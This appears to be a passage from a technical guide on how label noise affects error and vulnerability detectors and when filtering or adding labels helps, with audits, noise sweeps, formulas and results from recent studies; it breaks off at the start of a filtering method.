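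Filtering can help more when data are limited. In a small dataset, some kinds of clean item will by chance be mislabeled more often than others, and a flexible model may learn to flag those items. The guarantee that Menon and colleagues give for AUC also weakens as noise increases. Under class-conditional noise, the possible loss from imperfect training is proportional to 1 / (1 − *a* − *b*), so if both noise rates are 30%, it is two and a half times as large as with clean labels.

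Filtering can also help when the noise is instance-dependent. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks 60% of correct but hedged answers as errors, and only 1% of correct answers written plainly. A hedged answer with a 10% chance of being wrong is then labelled an error with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, while a plain answer with a 50% chance of being wrong is labelled an error with probability of only about 0.51. A detector trained on these labels ranks the hedged answer as more likely to be wrong, and no single threshold can fix that ranking. Removing the mislabelled hedged answers could fix it, if the filter can identify them.

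Label errors may be difficult to find in an audit. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) introduced human mistakes into existing datasets and, according to its abstract, found them harder to detect than the artificial noise researchers usually add.

### Two audits of vulnerability labels

Croft's and Risse's teams both audited functions labelled vulnerable in widely used datasets of C and C++ code.

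| Dataset | Correct labels, Croft and colleagues | Correct labels, Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 54% of 70 | 39 of 100 |
| Devign | 80% of 70 | 47 of 100 |
| DiverseVul | not audited | 65 of 100 |

Small samples don't explain the gap for Devign, since the 95% intervals, about 69% to 88% and 37% to 57%, don't overlap. Risse and colleagues suggest that Croft's team got a higher figure partly by including functions labelled secure, but Croft and colleagues write that they checked only "vulnerable" labels. Risse's other explanation, that the teams used different definitions, is more convincing. Croft's team counted ambiguous labels as correct, including some on functions that merely call a vulnerable one, while Risse's team accepted only the function that was the source of the flaw.

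The right definition depends on what the detector is for. If a flag is supposed to take a programmer straight to the faulty function, the stricter definition is appropriate, and by that standard about half of Devign's "vulnerable" labels are wrong.

Both teams also recorded why labels were wrong. Their categories have different names but cover roughly the same three problems.

| Reason for the wrong label | Big-Vul, Croft | Big-Vul, Risse | Devign, Croft | Devign, Risse | DiverseVul, Risse |
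|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset misidentified the security fix | 47% | 21% | 36% | 54% | 3% |
| The function changed only to accommodate the fix | 28% | 48% | 21% | 38% | 66% |
| The change had nothing to do with the fix | 25% | 31% | 43% | 8% | 31% |

Misidentified fixes often come from keyword searches, since a commit message containing the word "memory" may not describe a memory-safety problem. The second category covers functions edited only because of a fix elsewhere. Fixing a buffer overflow may require a new size parameter, for example, so the programmer also edits every function that calls the repaired one. Unrelated changes include new comments and tidier spacing. The percentages are rough, especially for Croft's audit of Devign, which found only 14 wrong labels.

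A clean function is much more likely to be wrongly labeled "vulnerable" if it calls a flawed function or if programmers often edit the two together. This makes the label noise at least partly instance-dependent, so adjusting the threshold may not be enough.

To measure how such labels affect the LineVul detector, Croft and colleagues trained it on the original data and tested it on the functions they had audited. Every test function had originally been labelled vulnerable, so every flag was correct under those labels. With corrected labels, precision fell by 29% on Devign and 50% on Big-Vul. In the two samples, 20% and 46% of the labels were wrong, so the detector seems to have flagged mislabelled functions at least as readily as truly vulnerable ones. Recall did not change significantly, but the test included no functions labelled "clean", so it could not show whether any of those were mislabelled.

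Many functions labeled "clean" may be vulnerable. Neither team audited these labels, and Croft and colleagues explain that no source can reliably establish that code is secure, so a "clean" label usually means only that nobody has reported a flaw. They cite an earlier study that found at least twice as many undiscovered vulnerabilities as known ones in its dataset. If that ratio is typical, at least two thirds of vulnerable functions have the wrong label, and a filter that examines only "vulnerable" labels will miss them all.

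Even a correct label may be of little use if the detector isn't given the information the reviewer used. Risse's reviewers could read the whole fix and any published vulnerability report. They concluded that none of the 151 truly vulnerable functions could be recognised as vulnerable from its own code alone. One function, for example, crashes if another part of the program passes it a zero, but nothing in the function shows whether that can happen. A simple model that only counted words nevertheless scored about as well as leading detectors on these datasets, presumably by learning incidental patterns. Reviewers should therefore also note whether each item contains enough information to justify its label.

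### Checking that the examples are relevant

The developer can also check whether the training examples resemble the items the detector will be used on, since an audit of label accuracy won't show this. One way is to collect a sample of items from actual use, label them in the same way, and compare their kinds of error, length and sources with those of the training data. A more direct test is to train a quick detector on the existing data and measure its AUC on the new sample.

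Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, ran a test of this kind for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They trained a critic, a model that predicts whether an agent's attempt at a programming task will succeed. They trained one version only on benchmark tasks, where automated tests determined whether each attempt had worked, and then tried it on 1,547 pieces of work the agent had done for real users.

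The critic did no better than chance. Its AUC was 0.48 for predicting whether developers would merge the work into their project, and 0.45 on the 1,083 pieces for which the researchers could measure how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. Its F1 score for predicting merges was 0.85, but that was high because developers merged about three quarters of the work and the critic predicted success almost every time.

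Merging and survival are imperfect measures of quality. A developer may repair bad code before merging it, or replace good code for reasons unrelated to quality. This noise tends to pull AUC towards 0.5, but it can't easily explain why another critic did much better on the same test. When Wang and colleagues added real work to the training data, including 4,266 pieces with a survival label, AUC for code survival rose to 0.65, and to 0.69 when the critic also learned to recognise 24 features of each interaction, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user.

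Real examples did not guarantee a good result, though. Two other versions trained on the same kinds of data reached only 0.51 and 0.54. The benchmark-trained critic also did poorly on a separate set of benchmark tasks (AUC 0.59), so irrelevant examples were probably not its only problem.

OpenHands' developers attribute the gap to differences between benchmarks and everyday programming. In *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), they point out that users change their goals during a session and care less about passing tests than about whether the work survives review. Removing mislabelled benchmark attempts would not have taught the critic to predict which work would survive.

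## Measuring what more labels buy and what wrong labels cost

An audit estimates how many labels are wrong, but not how much they hurt the detector. Before choosing a filter, the developer can plot a learning curve to measure how much the detector improves as the training set grows, and run a noise sweep to measure how much it deteriorates as they deliberately add wrong labels.

### Running the two experiments

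To plot a learning curve, the developer shuffles the training examples once and trains separate detectors on increasing portions, such as the first 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Because each subset contains all the smaller ones, any improvement comes from the added examples and not from drawing a better sample. Each subset should have the same share of "error" labels as the full set, since a random tenth of the running example might include very few errors.

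For a noise sweep, the developer trains on the full set several times, flipping a known share of the labels each time. The developer then tests every detector on the same items, which have hand-checked labels. If the test labels were wrong, the developer couldn't tell whether a drop in score came from a worse detector or from errors in the test labels.

Because errors are rare in the running example, flipping 10% of all labels would put "error" on 980 clean items and "clean" on only 20 faulty ones. The developer should therefore run a separate sweep for each direction of flip. The original labels also contain mistakes. If 10% are wrong at random and the developer flips 20%, the share of wrong labels becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%.

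Learning curves differ too much between tasks to use one task's curve for another. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026), news-topic classifiers in African languages reached 90% of their final score with 400 labels on average, while sentiment classifiers for social-media posts typically needed thousands of labels to come close to their final score.

### Intel's learning curve and noise sweep

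Khan and Misri of Intel ran both experiments on Laya, the model from the earlier fine-tuning example. Laya might decide, for instance, which department should handle a support ticket. It isn't an error detector, but its developers face the same choice between more labels and cleaner ones. A language model wrote 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items, and a row was kept only if the same model, without being shown the intended answer, chose it again. The study compared 19 fine-tuned versions of Laya.

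| Training rows | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (before fine-tuning) | 69.4% |
| 143 | 74.3% |
| 281 | 74.6% |
| 564 | 79.8% |
| 987 | 82.7% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% |
| 2,108 | 87.0% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% |

The first 143 rows produced more than a quarter of the total improvement, and the last 710 produced no measurable improvement on the test. Small differences in score between training sizes mean little, because two runs on 564 rows that differed only in random seed scored 2.3 points apart. The seed sets the order of the examples and other random choices in training.

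Extending the curve beyond the data is also risky. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that the slope at 50 examples predicted the final performance of chest X-ray classifiers well. However, Khan and Misri's fitted curve levelled off at 99.9%, which is implausible because a second language model's labels differed from 3.5% of the test labels. The fit is more believable near the data, where it suggests that another 100 rows would add about 0.1 points.

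A model trained on a small subset also gets fewer weight updates if the number of passes through the data is fixed. In four passes, Laya's weights changed 12 times on 143 rows, compared with 160 times on the full set. Training on the 143 rows for 54 passes raised accuracy to 76.2%, which closed only 15% of the gap with the full set. Most of the gap therefore probably came from having fewer rows.

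For the noise sweep, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers in the full training set.

| Wrong labels added | Test accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, easily confused option | 79.4% | −7.4 |

Random noise at 10% had no detectable effect, although the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. In the last row, all the mislabelled questions about logging in, for example, were labelled as questions about passwords. These mistakes did more than twice as much damage as the same number of random ones, probably in part because they were consistent.

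Real mistakes may resemble the confusable kind more than the random kind. When the second language model disagreed with a test label on a multiple-choice question, it chose the easily confused option in 16 of 33 cases (48%). Picking at random among the wrong options would have produced about 27%.

Noise also lowered Laya's confidence, which averaged 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels and 24.3 points below it with 40% random noise. Part of this shift may come from the final score adjustment, which also used noisy labels. An error detector whose scores moved this much would behave very differently at its old threshold, so a developer should choose a new threshold for each version.

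### The exchange rate between noisy and clean rows

Khan and Misri then used the clean learning curve to find how many clean rows would give the same accuracy as each noisy set.

| Noise | Rows used | Accuracy | Equivalent clean rows | Value of one noisy row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 1,413 | 79.7% | 481 | 0.34 |
| 20%, random | 2,818 | 83.5% | 1,098 | 0.39 |
| 20%, easily confused option | 2,818 | 79.4% | 455 | 0.16 |

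About 2,270 of the 2,818 rows still had the right label. A filter that removed every wrong label would therefore have improved accuracy if it kept more than about half of the correct rows, or about a fifth when the noise was the confusable kind. This assumes the surviving rows are typical, which is optimistic because filters tend to drop difficult examples.

Random label noise at 20% lowered performance by 5.6 points with half the training rows and by 3.4 points with all of them. Wrong labels therefore do more harm when a developer has few labels, but so does discarding doubtful examples.

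These trade-offs are rough estimates. Each result with noisy labels comes from a single run, and language models produced all the labels. The test items came from the same source as the training rows, so the curves may look different on real messages. The study also measured only accuracy, not precision or recall, so it doesn't show whether the same noise would make an error detector raise more false alarms or miss more errors.

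### A rule of thumb for random noise

For a two-class problem such as "error" or "clean", a simple formula estimates the exchange rate. If a random share *r* of *n* labels is wrong, the labels are worth roughly

*n*(1 − 2*r*)²

clean ones. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) states the rule in this form, and a simple case shows where it comes from.

Suppose training has to choose between detector A, which is wrong on 10% of items, and detector B, which is wrong on 20%. A detector disagrees with a label when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. If the detector's true error rate is *e*, it disagrees with a share of labels equal to

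*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*r* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*e*,

as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows. With 20% noise, A disagrees with 26% of the labels and B with 32%. A still looks better, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6, a factor of 1 − 2*r*.

In a small training set, chance can hide that gap. The random variation in the measured gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Flipping labels barely changes this variation, which depends mainly on how often A and B give different answers. To detect a gap 0.6 times as large just as reliably, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1 / 0.6²), so each noisy label is worth 0.36 of a clean one.

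If we replaced 40% of the labels with coin tosses, half the tosses would be right by chance, so 20% of the labels would be wrong. Only the 60% we didn't replace would still carry information. This share is 1 − 2*r*, where *r* is the fraction of wrong labels.

| Labels wrong at random | Value of one noisy label | Value of 10,000 noisy labels | Noisy labels needed to replace one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
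| 10% | 0.64 | 6,400 clean | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 3,600 clean | 2.8 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 400 clean | 25 |

Information theory gives a somewhat lower value for a noisy label. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) values cheap labels for medical images by the share of the information in the expert's label that each one provides. For two equally common classes and a noise rate of *r*, that share is 1 + *r* log₂ *r* + (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*), which is 0.53 at 10% noise, 0.28 at 20% and 0.03 at 40%.

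The rule of thumb matches Khan and Misri's results at 20% random noise, where they measured 0.34 and 0.39, but the match is partly luck. Most of Laya's questions had at least three options, and random mistakes do less harm when spread over several wrong answers. At 40% noise, the 2,818 rows should be equivalent to only 113 clean ones under the rule, but Laya did as well as it would have with about 440.

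The rule also lets a developer roughly compare the cost of correcting labels with the cost of buying more. If 10% of 10,000 labels are wrong at random, checking them all and fixing the errors should help as much as buying about 5,600 more labels of the same quality. At 20%, it should help as much as buying about 17,800 more. If checking a label costs as much as buying a new one, buying is cheaper when fewer than about 15% of labels are wrong. Checking usually takes an expert, which makes it more expensive and raises that threshold.

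A detector's tolerance for label noise also depends on the model. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in a task that classified reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 94% to 85% for the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 and from 94% to 58% for a half-billion-parameter Qwen2. At 30% noise, Llama-2 scored 95%, slightly higher than with clean labels, which is another reason to repeat runs before trusting small differences.

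### Why more labels don't fix systematic mistakes

The rule fails when mistakes follow a pattern. If a labeller marks most hedged but correct answers as errors, for example, more training data only makes the detector treat hedging as an error more reliably. *From Theory to Decision Rule* concludes that adding noisy labels never hurts when there is enough data, but it assumes the mistakes are independent.

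Noise may vary between items without causing this problem. Diochnos describes Massart noise, in which some items are more likely to be mislabelled than others, but every item is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. The majority label therefore tends to be correct for every kind of item. The average noise rate does not show whether this condition holds, because a dataset with only 5% wrong labels may have nearly all of them on one kind of item.

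Gupta and Joshi think this distinction explains an apparent conflict in research on training with automated checkers. The studies that found imperfect checkers good enough used random mistakes, but the study that found noisy data destructive used wrong labels that followed the model's own errors. Li and Sen likewise cite a 2022 study in which BERT, an older language model, performed well with artificial noise but much less well with realistic mistakes that depended on the item.

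A developer can include systematic labeling mistakes in a noise sweep. For example, if an audit found that most wrong "vulnerable" labels were on functions that call a flawed function, the developer can mislabel more of these callers and compare the drop in the detector's performance with the drop caused by the same number of random label flips.

### When fine-tuning makes a verifier worse

Wrong labels can also leave a detector worse than it was before fine-tuning. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) studied a verifier for a semantic cache, which saves a chatbot's answers and reuses them for similar questions. Similar questions can need different answers, such as one about pausing a subscription and one about cancelling it, so the verifier checks whether the saved answer suits the new question.

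The researchers fine-tuned a small verifier on 4,000 examples from each of three datasets: chatbot conversations (LmArena), web searches (SearchQueries) and questions from Quora. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed the verifier's AUC when they randomly flipped different shares of the training labels.

| Dataset | None flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
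| LmArena | +0.107 | +0.083 | +0.051 | +0.028 | −0.101 |
| SearchQueries | +0.017 | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.003 | −0.011 |
| Quora | +0.083 | +0.074 | +0.044 | +0.006 | −0.037 |

On all three datasets, fine-tuning helped until about 32% of the labels were flipped and hurt beyond that. The rule of thumb doesn't predict the harm. It treats 4,000 labels with 40% noise as equivalent to 160 clean ones, and in a separate test, 200 examples without added noise raised AUC by 0.030 on LmArena and 0.018 on Quora. The rule estimates how much useful information the labels contain, but it ignores the ability the verifier had before fine-tuning (an AUC of 0.60 to 0.72), some of which it may lose in training.

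Too few examples can do harm for the same reason. On SearchQueries, even without added noise, fine-tuning on 50, 200 or 500 examples lowered AUC, and it took 1,000 examples to raise it. A learning curve should therefore start with the untuned model. Otherwise, the developer may see steady improvement and not notice that the first few hundred examples made the detector worse.

Fine-tuning on messages to Amazon's customer-support account began to do harm somewhere between 5% and 10% noise, so the 32% limit is not safe to apply generally. Class imbalance is a more likely reason than the small training set that Xin and Abouelseoud suggest, because the noise tests on the other datasets also used 4,000 examples. Only 1.5% of the Amazon training examples were cases in which the saved answer could be reused, compared with roughly 40% to 77% of similar cases in the other datasets. Flipping 5% of 4,000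 such labels creates about 197 false "reusable" labels and leaves only 56 true ones. Error detectors often face classes this uneven, so they may tolerate far less random noise than 30%.

On messages to the cable company Comcast, fine-tuning lowered AUC from 0.86 to 0.68 even without added noise. With 2,000 training examples, AUC fell to 0.295, much worse than chance. Xin and Abouelseoud attribute this to a change in the share of reusable answers, from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% in the later test period. That can't be the whole explanation, because a change in class shares alone doesn't affect AUC. The messages or the company's replies probably changed too. If performance falls as the training set grows, the training examples may no longer resemble the test items, and filtering wrong labels won't fix that.

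The original labels also contained errors. One person checked 150 examples from the three main datasets and judged that 23% of the answers labelled unsuitable could be reused, while 9% of those labelled suitable could not. The true noise level was therefore probably above 32% when fine-tuning began to do harm. The added flips were random, but the researchers warn that mistakes in real user feedback may be systematic.

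### Early results on massive noise

In some early experiments, label noise appeared to do little harm. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and still got over 90% accuracy after adding 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, found that 60,000 digit labels, only 20% of them correct, were about as useful for training as 1,000 clean ones.

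Both results fit the idea behind the rule of thumb. With α random labels for every clean one, only a share 1 / (1 + α) of all labels carries information. The total number of labels needed should then grow in proportion to (1 + α)², and the number of clean labels in proportion to 1 + α. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels for 90% accuracy when α was 10, and 10,000 when it was 50. This fivefold increase is close to the 4.6-fold increase the formula predicts.

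The networks succeeded because each digit's correct label remained the most common one and the researchers had plenty of data. Even so, networks trained on clean labels always did better than those trained on the same number of noisy ones. The labelling mistakes did not depend on the individual image, so the experiments provide little evidence about a labeller who consistently misjudges one kind of difficult item.

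### Choosing between more labels and cleaner ones

A developer can use the learning curve and the pattern of mistakes found in the audit to decide whether to add labels or improve them. If the curve is still rising at the full dataset size by more than the variation between repeated runs, and the mistakes are mostly random, more labels should help. If the curve is flat, removing random mistakes will probably achieve little, because removing them has much the same effect as adding labels. Systematic mistakes can make the curve level off too low, and then only better labels will raise it.

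| | Mostly random mistakes | Mostly systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Curve still rising** | Collect more labels | Fix the cause of the mistakes, then collect more labels |
| **Curve flat** | Leave the labels alone and try a new threshold, a better model or more informative inputs | Clean the existing labels |

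## When a smaller filtered set beats the full one

Filtering makes a dataset smaller as well as cleaner, because every realistic filter removes some correct labels along with the wrong ones. For random mistakes, the rule of thumb gives a first estimate of whether that pays. A set with *C* correct labels and *W* wrong ones is worth about

(*C* − *W*)² / (*C* + *W*)

clean labels, which is *n*(1 − 2*r*)² written in counts. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels and a choice of two filters. Both keep 30% of the wrong labels, but the careful filter keeps 90% of the correct ones and the clumsy filter only 70%. The table shows how many clean labels each resulting set is worth.

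| Wrong labels | No filter | Careful filter | Clumsy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,400 | 7,240 | 5,450 |
| 20% | 3,600 | 5,580 | 4,030 |
| 40% | 400 | 2,670 | 1,670 |

At 10% noise, the clumsy filter leaves a training set that is less useful than the full one, even though it selects labels better than chance. The 6,600 labels it keeps are as useful as 5,450 clean ones, while a random 6,600 would be as useful as only 4,220.

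With unlimited data, the condition is simpler. In the theory of Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, each label has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and a filter keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Training succeeds if the correct labels that survive outnumber the wrong ones, so that (1 − *p*)φ > *p*ψ, or

*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The careful filter raises the limit from 50% noise to 75%. Below 50%, a large enough unfiltered set would do just as well, so the filter only saves the developer from collecting more data.

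Above the limit, volume doesn't help. Feng and colleagues trained a model to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers derived from a matrix, using answers from an earlier model that was right only about a fifth of the time. Training on ten million unfiltered answers, 50 times the earlier model's training data, produced a model worse than the earlier one, while a perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy.

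### "Less is more" in language models

The case for small training sets became prominent in 2023 with LIMA, which used a small curated set to teach a language model the style and format of helpful answers. In 2025, s1 and *LIMO* extended the idea to mathematics. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then kept only problems that much stronger models also rarely solved, and sampled across topics. Fine-tuning on the remaining 817 problems raised the score on AIME, a difficult American school competition, to 57.1%, compared with 6.5% for earlier fine-tuned models that used about 100 times as much data. They attribute this to the model having already learned the mathematics in its original training and needing only examples of how to use it in long solutions.

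Some of this may carry over to error detectors. A strong language model can already recognise many bugs, and a few examples may be enough to teach it what a particular team counts as an error. But LIMA, s1 and LIMO train models to write text, and a model can learn a way of writing by imitating good examples. A detector has to separate faulty items from clean ones, so it needs examples of both, including the rare kinds of error. For instance, Xin and Abouelseoud's verifier for web searches got worse when they fine-tuned it on 500 examples.

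Selecting hard examples is also riskier for a detector. Ye and colleagues had problems with known answers, so they could choose the ones that strong models failed. In a noisy set of bug labels, the examples where strong models repeatedly disagree with the label include many that are mislabeled. LIMO's method could therefore fill a small training set with mislabeled examples.

### A theory of when to discard data

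*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) examines when smaller training sets outperform larger ones. In its model, each item is a point with many numerical features, and the points form a round cloud. A flat boundary through the centre separates the two classes, which here are faulty and clean items. The labeller uses a flat boundary tilted away from the true one, so it mislabels every item that falls between the two.

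The labeller's quality, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between its boundary and the true one. Two boundaries at an angle θ enclose a pair of opposite wedges, which together contain a share θ/π of the items. The labeller's error rate is therefore

error = (1/π) arccos ρ.

The labeller is wrong on 10% of items when ρ is 0.95 (an angle of about 18°) and on 33% when ρ is 0.5 (60°).

A selector then chooses which examples to keep. It has its own boundary, whose quality ρ* converts to an error rate by the same formula. It can select by difficulty alone, keeping the share *p* of examples nearest to its boundary ("hard") or farthest from it ("easy"). It can also be label-aware, keeping an example only if the label matches the selector's prediction. Finally, a linear classifier, which can only learn a flat boundary, trains on the kept examples.

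The main theorem gives that classifier's error in the same form, as (1/π) arccos of the cosine between the learned boundary and the true one. The cosine depends on the quality of the labeller and the selector, how closely the two agree, the number of features per example, and which examples the selector keeps. In 15 simulated settings, the formula's predictions were off by an average of 1.8% of the measured error.

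When data is plentiful, the selector is excellent and the share to keep is fixed, the best examples to keep depend on how good the labeller is. If the labeller is excellent, the classifier should train on hard examples, because they lie near the boundary and show most precisely where it is. If the labeller is poor, easy examples are better, because the wrong labels are concentrated near the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues found the same reversal on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using one model to both label and select images. Keeping easy images worked better when that model had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

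Simulations of four situations also compared a selector that kept hard examples with one that chose at random. The table shows which choice gave the lowest error in each situation.

| | Strong labeller | Poor labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| 5,000 examples | Keep a small share of hard examples | Keep everything |

The reported settings for the one exception are inconsistent. If the labeller and the selector both match the truth, they must also match each other, but a footnote sets the cosine between them at 0.5.

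However, a later proof in *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) supports the result. It shows that with abundant data, perfect labels and a perfect selector, the best training set has only about twice as many examples as there are features, all from a thin band close to the boundary. With 1,000 features and 100,000 examples, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% for the full set and 0.23% for the best 2,000 examples.

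That tenfold improvement is unlikely in practice. A perfect selector contains the true boundary, so a developer who had one could use it as the detector. The full set also does badly partly because the classifier is trained with a squared loss, which penalizes even correct predictions on easy items if they are too confident. Most detectors use cross-entropy, which doesn't do this.

### Selecting by difficulty and removing wrong labels

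The four simulations varied only the selection by difficulty, which Wu treats as separate from data quality. The selector didn't use the labels, so the results don't show that removing wrong labels is useless. The strong labeller produced no wrong labels to remove. With the poor one, keeping hard examples meant keeping the region where the labeller made its mistakes.

Keeping easy examples might have changed the result for the poor labeller. Suppose the labeller is wrong on 25% of items (a ρ of 0.71), the selector is perfect and data are unlimited. A classifier trained on everything learns the labeller's boundary and has the same 25% error rate. According to the theory's formulas, training on only the easiest fifth lowers the error rate to about 12%, even though the selector ignores the labels.

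With the same labeller, a perfect label-aware selector would discard the 25% of examples with wrong labels, leaving an empty wedge between the labeller's boundary and the true one. Any boundary inside the wedge would fit the remaining labels perfectly. By symmetry, the classifier would settle in the middle, halving its error to 12.5%. Correcting the labels instead of discarding the examples would fill the wedge and reduce the error to zero. When mistakes are concentrated in one region, filtering therefore removes evidence about that region along with the misleading labels.

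Dohmatob and colleagues also derive an error formula for label-aware selection and test it with selectors that are wrong on 0% and 10% of items. They conclude that such selection can prevent model collapse, in which models deteriorate when they train on their own or other models' output. In their ImageNet experiment, a model repeatedly labelled images and then trained on its own labels. It got worse with each round when it used every image, but maintained its performance when a selector passed only hard images with valid labels.

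A developer may not need a separate, trusted selector. For data with 20% of the labels flipped at random, *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) proposes training a first model on the whole set, discarding the examples it misclassifies, and training again on the rest. But if the label errors are systematic, the first model may learn them, and the filtering would then discard correctly labeled examples.

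### Reading the mathematics results

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain why two sets of AIME results for versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model appear to conflict.

| Training examples | AIME 2024, all questions | Hardest AIME questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% (curated for s1) | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | | 52.1% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% (the pool for s1) | |
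| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million | | 64.9% |

The proposed explanation is that a few hard examples are enough for questions of average difficulty, where the base model is like a strong labeller, but more data helps on the hardest questions, where it is like a poor one.

The evidence for the first half of this argument is weak. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the difference between 56.7% and 53.3% is one question (17 correct against 16). The comparison still shows that 1,000 examples did about as well as 59,000, which is useful if training is expensive. The gain on the hardest questions is much larger, but the training sets came from different projects and differed in more than size. This may be why 114,000 examples did worse on those questions than 10,000.

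The analogy is also loose. In the theory, ρ is the quality of whoever labelled the training data. But Dohmatob and colleagues note that a larger model, such as DeepSeek's R1, wrote the solutions in datasets like these, so the base model was the learner, not the labeller. A simpler explanation is that 1,000 examples can't cover all the techniques the hardest questions require. A bug detector trained on heavily filtered data might likewise keep its average score but lose the ability to find unusual flaws.

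### What changes when errors are rare

In the 2026 conference version, Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that real data are more structured than a round cloud of points and that they don't cover non-linear models, which include almost all modern detectors. Their other assumptions matter more when errors are rare. They assume that the boundary runs through the centre of the cloud, so half of all items are faulty, and that the labeller mislabels faulty and clean items equally often. They also measure success only by accuracy.

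The theory concerns accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If filtering turned a detector that raises 100 false alarms and misses no errors into one that raises no false alarms and misses 100 errors, its accuracy would stay the same.

The rule of thumb has the same weakness. Suppose, as in the earlier audit example, that a labeller finds all 200 errors but also marks 490 clean items as errors, and the developer applies the careful filter.

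| | Full set | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| True "error" labels | 200 | 180 |
| False "error" labels | 490 | 147 |
| "Clean" labels, all correct | 9,310 | 8,379 |
| Worth in clean labels, by the rule | 8,136 | 8,128 |

Filtering raises the share of "error" labels that are true from 29% to 55%, which should reduce false alarms, but it also leaves the detector with 20 fewer real errors to learn from. According to the rule, filtering makes no difference. Weighing the two effects requires knowing how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss, which the theory leaves out.

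The filter also reduces the share of examples labelled "error" from 6.9% to 3.8%, so the new detector needs its own threshold.

### Filtered, random and full sets in 2026

Several experiments from 2026 compared a filtered set with a random subset of the same size, and some also included the full set. Most trained models to write text or act, not to detect errors.

Filtering's clearest success was with older models. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 models to follow instructions, using 5%, 10% or 15% of the available examples. Models trained on the selected subsets often matched or beat those trained on the full set, while models trained on random subsets frequently did worse, especially with the smallest subsets.

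In a robotics experiment, a smaller training set helped, but a random subset did about as well as a selected one. *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?* (2026) reports a success rate of 50.0% after training on 40,000 recordings of people, 54.3% with a selected 5,000, and 53.7% with a random 5,000. Training eight times as long on the full set raised its score by only 0.3 points, so a lack of training doesn't explain why it did worse than these subsets. The 95% interval for the difference between the two subsets runs from −13 to +14 points, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction. Another selection method reached only 46.4%.

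Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found no benefit from selection when they taught models to reason in Greek. They chose 15,607 of about 59,000 examples using a score that rewarded signs of real reasoning, such as noticing a flaw and backtracking. The model trained on these did no better than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. Most of the full set had already passed a check that the final answer was correct, so they were choosing among examples that were mostly right.

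Their experiment also shows that random variation can easily be mistaken for an effect of filtering. Three runs of one configuration that differed only in random seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that it would take about 40 runs of each version to reliably detect a difference of 3.2 points, which is larger than many published gains from filtering.

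The result can also depend on the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter that predicts which training examples will make a model misbehave. Using it to remove 244 of 1,000 examples reduced a small Qwen model's misbehaviour score from 0.0205 to 0.0092, while removing 244 at random raised the score to 0.0408. The filter also worked better than random removal on an Nvidia model. Random removal worked better on GPT-4.1, and a second run of the filter's selection gave the same ranking.

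The comparison closest to error detection comes from *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026), which tested a model that grades short exam answers. Accuracy was on average 2.1 points higher with a selected subset than with a random one, and 1.2 points higher when the researchers repeated training with the examples in a different order. Both differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated repeated measurements from the same training run as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. The gain is also an average over the course of training, so it doesn't show how much better the finished grader was, or whether it failed fewer good answers or passed fewer bad ones.

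## Choosing a filter and what to do with suspect examples

The careful and clumsy filters in the earlier calculations had known error rates. In practice, a developer has to find wrong labels without knowing the right ones. Most methods flag labels that disagree with a model's prediction, and they differ mainly in where that prediction comes from.

### Ranking by held-out loss

The simplest method uses the training penalty, also called the loss.

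1. Split the examples into several parts, or folds, such as ten.
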